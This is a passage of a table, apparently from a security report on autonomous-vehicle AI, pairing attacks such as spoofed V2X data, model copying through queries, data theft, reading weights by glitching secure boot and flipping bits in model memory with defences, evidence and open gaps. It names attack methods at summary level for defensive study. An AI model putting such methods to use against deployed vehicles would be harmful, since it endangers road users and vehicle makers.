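| False V2X or sensor data | Signatures, comparison with independent sensors | One comparison method detected 91.5% of attacks in 2023, but existing defences detected at most about 13% of a subtler attack in 2026 | An approved participant can sign false data |
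| Copying a model from its answers | Query limits, less detailed outputs, detection of unusual queries | Hiding probabilities multiplied the queries needed for small networks by 20 | Nobody can calculate a safe limit for a complex model |
| Stealing data from servers | Access control, encryption, early deletion | Waymo's records let it reconstruct an insider's theft, but only months later | Some employees need access to very large sets of recordings |
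| Reading a model from the driving computer | Secure boot, repeated checks, encrypted weights | A glitch bypassed secure boot on Tesla's hardware 4 about once in 206 attempts | Some keys pass through readable memory, and emissions may reveal weights |
| Corrupting a model in memory | Error correction, early refresh, checksums, monitors | Error correction would have fixed all eight flips found on one graphics card, but another attack worked despite refresh protection | Many checks omit biases, and no published study has tested a production driving computer |
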